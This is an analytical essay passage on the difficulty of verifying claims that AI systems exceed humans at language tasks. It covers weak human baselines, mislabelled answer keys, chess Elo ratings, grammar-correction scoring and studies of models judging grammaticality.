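Declerck and colleagues collected examples like this from tasks where people had done suspiciously badly, and they don't estimate how common such errors are. Annotators for *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) marked 13% of the questions in their version of the BoolQ dataset as unanswerable, although the original answer key had a yes or no for each. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and the passage didn't mention Australia.

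Some items have no clear answer even with a perfect key. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants tried six items from WiC. One asked whether "fall" has the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work." The key's answer is yes, but 17 people said no and 7 said yes. Across all six items, 52% of the votes agreed with the key, which is about chance, and the majority agreed with it on only three items. Six items are far too few to represent the test, and people's average of 80% on WiC suggests that most items are clearer than these, but they show how a person can lose marks without misunderstanding any English.

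Nangia and Bowman tried to measure the effect of unclear items by keeping only those on which all five workers agreed. People's average lead over BERT on GLUE grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Declerck and colleagues take this as confirmation that unclear guidelines had lowered people's scores. It probably is, in part, but selecting items on which people agree also selects items they find easy, so we should expect some increase in their lead anyway.

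Systems can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In natural language inference, the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another, so someone who sees only the second sentence should have to guess. Declerck and colleagues cite research on several datasets in which models did surprisingly well with only the second sentence. The crowd workers who wrote the false sentences often just added a negative word, and the models learned that "not" usually meant "false". A person who hasn't seen thousands of labelled examples has no way to know this. When other researchers built tests on which such cues didn't work, BERT's accuracy fell from nearly human to chance or below.

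Declerck and colleagues see a similar cue in CommitmentBank. A speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the answer key lists "they should abolish it" as false. They object that not thinking something is true doesn't make it false, and say that such patterns help machines and confuse people. This example is weaker than the others. The workers were asked what the speaker believes, and someone who says "I don't think they should" normally means they shouldn't. People also scored 97.4 on the task, so the pattern can't have confused them often.

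### Human baselines since 2025

The systems at the top of the 2022 leaderboards had been trained on examples of each task. ChatGPT, which had not, scored only 58.0 in early 2023 on COPA, where guessing gives 50. Current models are far more capable than either, so the old scores don't show how current models compare with people. The criticism still matters if researchers continue to measure human performance in the same way, and recent reviews suggest that many do.

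The most direct evidence is a position paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. They recommend that evaluators say which population the participants represent, recruit enough of them, give people and models identical tasks, account for effort, and report the uncertainty in the gap between human and model scores.

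Other reviews found related problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined 445 tests of language models and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area and that the tests' creators rarely used statistical testing. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. They read 284 papers in full, used a language model to help analyse over 1,800 more, and found that details of the procedure were frequently missing. Their review is about people as judges rather than competitors, but it is relevant here because a claim that a system writes better than people requires both.

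AI companies' own reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The standard also asks developers to describe any differences between the human test and the model's test. They should briefly justify summarising people's scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting checklist, lists piloting the test and calibrating baselines among the steps to take before an evaluation.

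These checklists make weak baselines easier to spot but don't require stronger ones. A developer could follow every reporting rule and still compare a model with ten tired crowd workers.

### Unproven claims and false claims

A weak baseline leaves a claim of superhuman performance unproven, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Declerck and colleagues write that without results from a fair comparison, "we cannot even claim the opposite", that people are still better than systems.

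Some of the choices behind SuperGLUE also favoured people. Its workers had passed a selection test, earned reasonable pay and voted in groups of five, so a system had to do better than a typical crowd worker to beat them. Wang and colleagues also left out tasks on which BERT had already beaten their human baseline. On PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two similar sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. Leaving out such tasks made sense for a test intended to leave room for progress, but it is part of the reason people started with a higher average score than AI systems on SuperGLUE.

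A stronger human baseline may reduce a system's lead without removing it. The best systems led people by 8.3 points of exact match on the original SQuAD, where the human score came from single answers. They led by 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, where the human score came from a majority vote. The two versions have different questions, so the stronger baseline may not account for the whole difference.

Hartmann's pronoun experiment allows a closer comparison because it used the same answer key for everyone. The best model's lead over the crowd workers was nearly twice its lead over the linguistics students, so the weaker baseline exaggerated the difference. The difference was still real, since the model also beat the majority vote of the students and self-described experts.

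Declerck and colleagues also argue that systems should be able to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman. In 2023 they described getting explanations from models as highly challenging. Chatbots now explain almost anything on request, although the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The requirement seems too strict in any case, since chess programs are called superhuman even though they can't explain their moves. Explanations are more useful for finding out whether a system has relied on a cue. Declerck and colleagues also want them from the human participants, to expose ambiguous questions.

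### How to settle a disputed claim

Suppose a developer says that a model answers BoolQ questions better than people do, and a critic says the human baseline was too weak. A new comparison could settle the disagreement if both sides agreed on the following before seeing any results.

- The claim names a group of people, and the participants come from it. "Better than crowd workers" needs crowd workers, and "better than careful readers" needs people with training, time and a reward for accuracy.
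- People and the model answer the same questions, with the same instructions and examples. The questions are new, so that the model can't have seen them in training.
- The human score is either an average or a vote, and the claim says which.
- The organisers publish each person's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend, so that others can calculate the scores of the best and worst participants.

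The answer key still has to be checked. On a yes-or-no test, only the questions on which the people and the model disagree need checking, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the gap between their scores doesn't change. If they answer 1,000 questions and disagree on 120, independent readers decide each of the 120 from the passage, without knowing the key's answer or which side gave which answer. The readers discard any question that the passage doesn't settle.

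If none of the 120 questions is discarded and the two sides are equally good, the model should win about 60. Chance alone would put its total between 49 and 71 about 95% of the time. A result of 75 to 45 would therefore support the developer's claim, with a lead of 30 questions in 1,000, or three percentage points. If the model won 62 to 58, the claim would remain unproven. To test whether the model depends on cues, the organisers could reword some of the questions without changing the answers and see whether its score drops more than people's.

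The procedure assumes that readers can tell which side is right. That is reasonable for BoolQ, because the evidence is in the short passage they are given. It is much less safe when the two sides disagree about a medical diagnosis or the quality of an essay, because the readers may know no more than the people the model is supposed to have beaten.

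## The case that human judges cannot measure far above their own level

In 1970 the chess program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments, but it was no match for a grandmaster. Manheim imagines researchers at the time measuring such programs' progress by having grandmasters grade their moves. He thinks this would have worked for decades, because the programs whose moves grandmasters liked best would also have been the strongest players. It would have stopped working by the late 1990s, when the best programs were about as strong as the best people and the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won games. Ten years later every chess program was better than the best people, and the grades would have been meaningless.

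Chess escaped this problem because programs can play each other, and from the results organisers calculate an Elo rating for each one. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Suppose that program A scores 76% against the world champion and program B scores 76% against A. Each result implies a lead of 200 points, so B is 400 points above the champion and should score about 91% in a match between them, even if they never play. The formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, which is only roughly true, but it allows people to measure programs far above their own level.

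Manheim also uses games between programs to show that programs didn't become far better than the best human players until about ten years after Deep Blue's victory. The essay *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* gives similar dates. Several grandmasters had lost to programs by 1989, eight years before Deep Blue's victory, and programs took another ten years after it to establish their dominance. Manheim adds that a grandmaster might not have been able to tell, just from playing a program, whether it was slightly or far better.

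Unlike a game, advice has no rules that determine a winner. If two chatbots each tell a patient what to do about back pain, someone has to decide which advice is better. Researchers have proposed methods that don't need a stronger judge, but those methods can't rely on such rules either.

Manheim's hardest case is a system that chooses better treatments than doctors do. It might prescribe a medicine that doctors would avoid, and if doctors assess its choices, they will mark that prescription as an error. If the system detects a cancer that doctors can't see, a later scan will show that it was right. But doctors who reject a treatment don't give it, so they never find out that it would have worked.

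A clinical trial could get around this. Researchers could give some patients the treatments the system recommends and others the treatments their doctors recommend, then compare the patients' health. Nobody would have to understand why the system's choices worked. However, an ethics committee would have to approve the trial first, and its doctors are unlikely to approve a treatment they consider harmful. A trial is therefore most realistic when the system's choices look odd rather than dangerous.

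### What a faulty answer key does to a score

The grandmasters' grades are in effect an answer key with mistakes in it. A short calculation shows how such a key distorts the scores of strong systems. Take a test of yes-or-no questions on which the key is right 90% of the time. A system matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If the system is right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent of the key's errors, its score is

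0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*).

| System | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the key's | 95% | 86% |
| Right 95% of the time, and wrong only where the key is also wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Copies the key, including its mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The perfect system loses a mark on every question the key gets wrong, while the least accurate of the four gets full marks. On this test, a system can score above 90% only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. A system that scores 96% must have repeated them on at least 6% of the questions, so its true accuracy is at most 94%. Above 90%, each extra point scored lowers the system's highest possible accuracy.

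Comparing the system with people doesn't solve this. A person who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the key's, scores 82%. A developer could report that the copying system beats this person by 18 points, although both are right equally often.

The same rule holds outside this example. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, a faulty answer key commonly makes a system look less accurate than it is when the key's errors are independent of the system's, and more accurate when the two strongly tend to make the same errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this bias in medical scans. Researchers count every disagreement with the reference diagnosis as an error by the new test, even though an inexperienced reader or a blurred image can make the reference wrong.

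Models often learn the mistakes in the labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. One of these was ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They took the ImageNet photographs whose wrong labels people had been able to correct, and scored 34 models against both the wrong and the corrected labels. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, ranked last on the wrong labels and first on the corrected ones.

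The method probably exaggerated this reversal. Northcutt and colleagues used the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to find the wrong labels, and people then confirmed the labels ResNet-50 had suggested. This favors models that make similar guesses. Correcting the labels also left the ranking on the whole test largely unchanged, because only about 3% of the photographs had their labels corrected.

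Wrong labels matter more on difficult tests. Researchers who build a test from items that earlier models got wrong will collect mislabeled items along with hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)* examined such a test, ImageNet-Hard, and found that 51% of the best model's supposed errors were on images for which the key accepted no correct answer. In 13% of its supposed successes, the model matched the key by naming something that wasn't in the picture. With a faulty key, a model's correct answers can therefore be marked wrong and its mistakes marked right.

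For language, the best evidence comes from *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which studied yes-or-no questions about whether a short text agrees with its source. In one example, the source names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016", but the answer key marks them as disagreeing. Two experts re-examined every item on which the combined answer of four language models differed from the key, without seeing either answer.

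Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts agreed with them over two-thirds of the time. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. However, the experts reviewed only disagreements, so they could not find mistakes that the models shared with the original labels, and their corrections could never lower the combined models' score.

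These results support Manheim's point about fixed answer keys but weaken his point about human judges. The models were right where the key was wrong, and people could see this once they looked again. Any careful reader could correct the mistake about Clinton. To support his point about human judges, Manheim needs cases in which even the most careful judge would agree with the key.

### Programs that rank above human judges

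Translation may provide such cases, because researchers have no higher authority than expert raters. Researchers score translations with programs called *metrics* and rank these metrics by how closely they agree with people. The standard ground truth for this ranking is still experts' records of the errors in each translation (*Mind Which Bird You Favour*, 2026). In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) asked where other human raters would rank among the metrics.

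They took seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, covering four language directions such as English to German, in which several people had rated the same translations. One set of ratings, from experts who had marked every error and its severity, served as the answer key. The researchers then ranked the other human evaluators and the metrics together by their agreement with the key. A human evaluator could be a group of raters who had each covered part of the test, but nobody contributed to both the key and a human evaluator compared with it, because that would have inflated their agreement.

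The first measure assessed how well an evaluator ranked whole translation systems. For each pair of systems, statistical tests of whether the first was better gave one p-value from the key and another from the evaluator. The evaluator's score for the pair was 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so it scored lower if it found a clear difference where the key did not. Human evaluators were alone in the top group only in the two test sets from 2020. In four of the other five, at least one metric shared the top group with them, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the last, English to Spanish in 2024, two metrics ranked above the only human evaluator, with scores of about 86 compared with about 80.

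The second measure was how well an evaluator ranked different translations of the same passage. A metric placed above every human evaluator in four of the seven test sets.

Proietti and colleagues say it would be premature to claim parity. The second measure seems to favour the finely graded scores that metrics give over the coarser ones that people give. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. In the 2023 English-to-German test set, most human evaluators were in the same group as BLEU, a simple metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. That set had only 145 passages, so its results may be unreliable.

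The translations may also have been too easy to judge. On the 2024 test set, a metric that assesses only fluency matched the human evaluator at ranking systems and beat the evaluator at ranking individual translations. A metric that ignores faithfulness to the original should do badly unless nearly all the translations are faithful and differ only in small points of style. Proietti and colleagues recommend harder comparisons, since other research has found that metrics can miss wrong numbers and wrong word senses.

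Their most serious doubt is about what it means when a metric ranks above a human expert. The metric may agree with the key more often because it judges translations better, or because it has learned how these particular raters score. They cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers explicitly optimised it to match the raters.

Proietti and colleagues also used other human evaluators' ratings as the answer key, and people still ranked level with the metrics or below them, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual group of raters. But all the raters may share habits, such as overlooking the same kind of error, and a metric that had learned those habits could agree with each group more than the groups agree with each other. The same could happen if a metric had learned the raters' common standard without their individual mistakes, which would be a real improvement.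 The rankings can't distinguish between these explanations.

A human-written reference can cause similar trouble when people judge translations. At the 2019 contest that Poibeau criticised, raters compared German-to-English translations with a reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation (2020)* suggests that a second human translation may have lost marks for differing from that reference, which could have helped the best system reach parity.

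### Judging and doing

Cunningham's argument from tacit knowledge relies on people being able to judge work they could not have produced. If their ability to judge exceeds their ability to produce by enough, they can also measure systems that perform well above their own level.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators (2022)* suggests that in many tasks it is easier to tell that an answer is wrong than to write a good one, and gives the example of criticising a poor story plot. But the difference in difficulty depends on the task. A hash function turns a text into a short code. Finding a text that produces a given code can be practically impossible, while checking a proposed text takes a single calculation. If the task is to compute the code, there may be no difference, because the obvious way to check the answer is to compute it again.

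Some chess moves are much easier to check than to find, while others are nearly as hard to check. Suppose a program gives up its queen and forces checkmate three moves later. A club player who would never have found the idea can follow it to the end and see that it works. If the program instead moves a pawn to get a slightly better position thirty moves later, the same player would need to play nearly as well as the program to check the move.

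Several studies have found that the ability to judge an answer can exceed the ability to produce one. *The Future of Facts (2026)* notes that psychologists have long distinguished remembering a name from picking it out of a list. It also cites research in which language models preferred a stronger model's outputs to their own, even though they couldn't produce outputs of that quality. Manheim argues that this ability to recognize work better than one's own will eventually fail.

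*Hard2Verify (2025)* had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own work step by step, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. All three models were better at checking than at solving on all but a few problems. A model that approved every step would get the same score for both, so the higher checking scores mean that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. *UQ (2025)* tested OpenAI models of increasing strength on hard questions and found that their ability to check another model's answers grew faster than their ability to answer. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that rejected every answer would also look accurate if most of the answers were wrong.

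Both experiments used language models as judges, on questions where an answer or a step is right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether people can judge prose that is better than their own. The experiment Cunningham cites, in which raters usually preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones, is closer to that case. However, the professional designers in Zhu and colleagues' study often disagreed with each other, so skill at design did not make them consistent judges of it.

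Judges can also learn from an explanation. Someone grading answers about "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" would probably mark the literal reading wrong, then change the mark after seeing the sentence about banning missiles. Similarly, a radiologist who can't see a cancer may recognise it once the system points to a faint shadow and shows how it has changed since the last scan. A grade from a judge who has heard the system's reasons is worth more than one from an answer key written beforehand.

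This only works if the system's reasons can be explained. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* describes a second gap, between recognising a flaw and being able to explain it to people, and suggests that statistical arguments may often be correct but hard to justify. A system might detect a cancer from thousands of tiny differences in brightness, none of which means anything to a radiologist. A judge who can't check an answer may also be unable to check the explanation, and may accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons sound plausible.

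### Better, and by how much

A judge can fail to see that a system is better than people, or can see that it is better but not by how much. Suppose a judge of translations notices every obvious mistake, such as a missing sentence, but no subtle ones, such as a joke mistranslated as an insult, and suppose all mistakes count equally.

| Translator | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Total | Mistakes the judge sees |
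|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| System A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The judge correctly decides that systems A and B are better than the person, but can't tell that B is far better than A. The judge's more serious error is rating system C as worse than the person, even though C makes half as many mistakes.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) provides direct evidence that weaker judges misjudge the size of a difference. Professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did. The human translations were still better, so the non-experts underestimated the human lead. They might underestimate a machine's lead for the same reason.

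Manheim gives an example that doesn't involve judgement. He says self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, so we know they are safer. But they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. Similarly, we can't tell from a saturated exam how much harder an exam the best systems could have handled.

How serious this problem is depends on what "superhuman" means. Manheim uses the word for systems far better than the top humans, so judges who can't tell how large a system's lead is can't confirm that it qualifies. The weaker claim that a system translates better than a stated group of professionals requires only judges who can tell which translation is better, and people can sometimes do that without being able to translate as well themselves.

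Manheim says the difficulty of measuring abilities far above our own should worry us most when the ability is dangerous. Suppose a developer knows that a model writes more convincing fraudulent emails than any criminal, but not how much more convincing. The developer then knows that the model needs safeguards, but not how strong they have to be.

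## Error-free grammar as a sign of superhuman language

Chatbots can write pages of English without a misplaced comma, and some people take this as a sign that they already handle language better than we do. Even sceptics accept that language models handle written text without many obvious grammatical errors. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues granted this in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (December 2025), where they argued that a recent OpenAI model lacked basic knowledge of sentence structure.

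Error-free grammar on a single page doesn't show superhuman ability, because a good proofreader can also produce a page without errors. A system could still beat people over thousands of pages, because people get tired, or on sentences so tangled that people lose track of them.

Being good at grammar also involves several abilities. English speakers correctly pronounce the "s" in "dogs" like a "z" and the "s" in "cats" like an "s", but few could explain the rule. Most can also tell that "I eated an apple" is wrong. Correcting a foreign student's essay is harder, because the corrector has to work out what the student meant. A system might be better than people at one of these and worse at another.

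### How much a clean page proves

Suppose a reader checks 300 sentences by a model and finds no errors. If each sentence has an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest error rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so the reader can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of sentences.

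An upper bound of 1% isn't very impressive, because a writer who makes a mistake in one sentence in a hundred will still produce an error-free page of 20 sentences 82% of the time. To show that a model makes fewer mistakes than a proofreader who leaves one in every thousand sentences, the reader would need about 3,000 error-free sentences.

The sentences also have to be independent, and sentences from the same essay often aren't. If the 300 sentences come from 15 essays, and a model that makes a mistake in an essay repeats it throughout, the reader has only 15 independent observations, and up to 18% of the model's essays could contain the mistake.

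Finally, the reader may miss errors. If she notices only half of them, a clean sample of 300 sentences bounds the error rate at 2% instead of 1%. Reading more sentences won't reveal mistakes she can't notice because she makes them herself.

### Correcting other people's writing

In *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected ten people's corrections of the same 50 essays by 25 non-native speakers of English to find out how much competent readers differ. One sentence was "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." The ten people produced nine different versions, including "plays an important role", "plays a vital role" and "is playing a vital important role". One person left the sentence as it was.

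Researchers usually score a correction by comparing its changes with those in a reference. *Precision*, P, is the share of the corrector's changes that match the reference, and *recall*, R, is the share of the reference's changes that the corrector also made. The usual summary is

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R),

which gives more weight to precision, since a needless change can mislead a learner. The table shows three imaginary correctors of an essay for which the reference contains ten changes.

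| Corrector | Changes made | Changes that match | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 71.4 |
| Thorough | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 69.0 |
| Fixes everything and also polishes ten correct phrases | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 55.6 |

The last corrector removed every error and got the lowest score.

Bryant and Ng scored each of their ten people's corrections against the others'. The average score rose from 45.91 with one other person as the reference to 72.58 with all nine, because each correction could match more versions. People agreed more about errors with few possible fixes, such as a missing plural "-s", than about word choice. Many of the mismatches were different ways of writing good English, so a score of 72.58 doesn't mean that people got a quarter of their corrections wrong.

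The figure is a human ceiling of the kind described earlier, and a system could exceed it by learning which corrections people most often choose. In 2015 no system was close. The best entry from a contest the year before scored 53.47 when measured against nine people's corrections, or 74% of the human score. Measured against one person's corrections, it reached only 61% of the human score, so even this percentage depended on the number of references. *Near Human-Level Performance in Grammatical Error Correction* (Grundkiewicz and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2018) said its systems were closer to human performance than any previously reported.

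The ten people also differed in how much they changed. In the same essays, one made 2,391 changes (about one every 13 words) and another made 5,560 (about one every 5 words). Some of the extra changes were surely matters of taste. If they had all corrected real errors, the person who made the fewest changes would have missed at least 57% of the errors. If a reader like that found no errors in a sample of 300 sentences, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2.3%.

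### Fluent corrections that lose marks

Language models make the problem with references worse because they rewrite so much. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) defines *overcorrection* to include changing already grammatical text to make it more fluent. Changing "has an effect on" to "affects" is usually harmless, but it lowers the model's measured precision.

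It can be hard to decide whether such a change is an improvement. *JELV* (2025), which presents a program for judging individual changes, gives the example of replacing "help build" with "foster". Even experts had to discuss cases like this before they could agree. It can also be unclear where a change begins and ends. Cutting "vital important" to "vital" can count as deleting one word or as replacing two words with one, and *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that small differences of this kind can greatly affect the score.

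In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), researchers tried to make models more restrained by deliberately having one overcorrect text and then asking GPT models to undo the unnecessary changes. They expected this to help, but scores fell, more for GPT-4-Turbo than for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It is unclear from the scores whether the larger model was worse at leaving text alone or made good changes that the reference didn't contain.

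Comparisons with human preferences suggest that references are at least part of the problem. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared several scoring methods with people's judgements of corrected sentences. Scores from reference-based methods matched those judgements reasonably well at first, but the match often weakened when the comparison included more fluent rewrites. Methods without references were generally more stable.

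The closest-gold method also avoids penalizing valid rewrites, because its reference is the system's own output with only the remaining errors corrected. Using this method, Rozovskaya and Roth (2026) found in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* that GPT-4 did better than the best older correction systems in almost all the languages they tested. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models can probably do better. However, the comparison was with other programs, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 outperforms professional editors.

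Researchers also use language models as judges. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) reports a Kendall rank correlation of 0.662 between GPT-4's evaluations and people's, higher than for any earlier method. If there are no ties, this means GPT-4 and people put about 83% of pairs in the same order. But a model may prefer corrections that resemble its own. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, found that different language models had very similar correction patterns, with a correlation of 0.947. A second model is therefore a poor independent check on the first.

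A fairer test would have editors and a model correct the same essays, then have other editors compare the results without knowing who made them. The judges would need to report remaining errors, changes of meaning and unnecessary changes separately, because a corrector who polishes every sentence may leave few errors but alter the meaning and make many needless changes.

### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

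Researchers also dispute whether models can recognise bad grammar at all. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times, and only 57% of the 2,400 answers were right. The models also changed their answers when asked about the same sentence again. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were about as accurate as the models on the grammatical ones but far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

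The main problem was that the models judged too many sentences grammatical. One of them, davinci3, gave that answer for 89% of the sentences and was right on 56% of all sentences. Because half of the sentences were grammatical, these figures imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and rejected only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests a model's ability to interpret "grammatically correct" as well as its command of English. They instead measured the probability a model gives to a sentence. For each original sentence, they wrote another that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, as in "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table". A model passes if it gives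 the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

On this test, davinci2 and davinci3 scored perfectly or nearly so on every type of sentence except those with clauses nested inside each other, on which people were right only 47.1% of the time. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people accepted it.

This shows that the models had learned a great deal about English grammar, but their task was easier than the one people did. The participants saw one sentence at a time and had to accept or reject it. A model's probabilities can't easily be used to do this, since a long correct sentence full of rare words is usually less probable than a short wrong one. Probability can also differ from human judgement in other ways. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for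 pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed about which was more likely. On these pairs, even GPT-2, the model that agreed with people most, differed significantly from them.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the original task with the instructions people had received, which asked for one of two letters as the answer. The two older models still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, did better than people. The newer models may have had an advantage because the full list of sentences was online and could have been in their training data. The human baseline was also small, with only ten people for each type of sentence.

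### Whose judgement was correct?

If the result holds, GPT-4 judged English grammar more accurately than English speakers did. This is possible even if English is whatever its speakers accept, because the answer key follows linguists' rules. The key differs from ordinary speakers' judgments in two ways.

One of the ungrammatical sentences began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and ended "was stolen later". It sounds fine to a hurried reader, but it has three subjects, the trophy, the athlete and the restaurant, and the athlete has no verb. Most people who missed this would agree that the sentence is ungrammatical once they had matched each subject to a verb, so a model that noticed the missing verb would have done better than they did by their own standard.

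The key also rejected "themselves" as a pronoun for one person. Participants split into two groups, one that followed the key and another that accepted every sentence. Hu and colleagues argue that the second group speaks a different variety of English. The key marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, but 43% of participants accepted it. A model that rejects these sentences agrees with the linguists, but that doesn't show it knows English better than the people who accept them.

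*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification. A study can separate linguists' standards from laypeople's by collecting judgments from both groups. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) did this for 148 constructions, some of which linguists had classed as only marginally grammatical, and compared both groups with ChatGPT. Such a comparison can show where a model agrees with linguists but not with ordinary speakers, which a single answer key would hide.

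Murphy and colleagues, who include all three members of Dentella's team, later tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. In one set, it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences, so it had no general bias toward saying yes. But it also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. It got 13 of 16 right, while a model that rejected everything would have got 11.

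Some of those labels are also doubtful. One sentence labeled grammatical was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul". Murphy and colleagues defend the label on the grounds that Saul could be a prize, such as a pet or a robot. Even so, many native speakers would reject the sentence, as the model did.

The model's other mistakes are more telling because they involve illusions that also fool people. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which seems to make sense until you try to say what it means, and "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", another sentence with a missing verb. A system that shares these illusions has no advantage over a person reading quickly. When asked to grade sentences on a scale, the model correctly rated only one of ten borderline sentences as partially acceptable.

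The model also had trouble writing ungrammatical sentences on purpose, which a person can do by reciting random words. Asked for one, it produced a strange but grammatical sentence. Asked to break a rule of its choice, it offered "Who did who see?", which English speakers can use. It produced ungrammatical sentences only after the researchers had pointed out its mistakes. These were small, informal tests of a model that is now old, but they show that a system can write correctly without being able to say reliably what makes a sentence correct.

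### Analysing language like a linguist

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) provides the best evidence of explicit knowledge. It tests *metalinguistic* ability, the ability to analyse language as a linguist does, and its revised version includes OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. The 120 test items were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the results by majority vote.

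In one task, the models had to draw tree diagrams for sentences with two meanings. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled, and each meaning needs its own tree. Another task required trees for sentences with phrases inside phrases of the same type. A third covered words that have moved, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?", which belongs with "arrive" but comes at the front.

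The last task used 30 invented languages with 40 words each. In one of them, the model had to find the rule behind words such as "affo", "pozzija" and "amessi", where sounds like "f", "z" and "s" become long between two vowels. Few real languages do this, so the model couldn't just guess a common rule.

| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for sentences with two meanings | 63% | 33% or less |
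| Trees for phrases within phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Trees showing moved words | 93% | 20–27% |
| Where the sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | under 14% |

All of the models scored almost perfectly at detecting whether a sentence had two meanings, but this is much weaker evidence than the trees. Every sentence in that task had two meanings, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks.

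One of o1's answers may go beyond what people can comfortably do. Asked to add another layer of embedding to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented," it wrote "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." The new sentence is almost unreadable but grammatical. Nietzsche admired the philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, and the prose expressed the worldview. A linguist could build such a sentence on paper, so this is a case of better performance by rules that people already accept.

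The headline of Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language* claims that the models do so "as well as a human expert". But o1 failed on 11 of the 30 invented languages, and there is no human baseline because no human group took the test, although a class of linguistics students could have done so in an afternoon.

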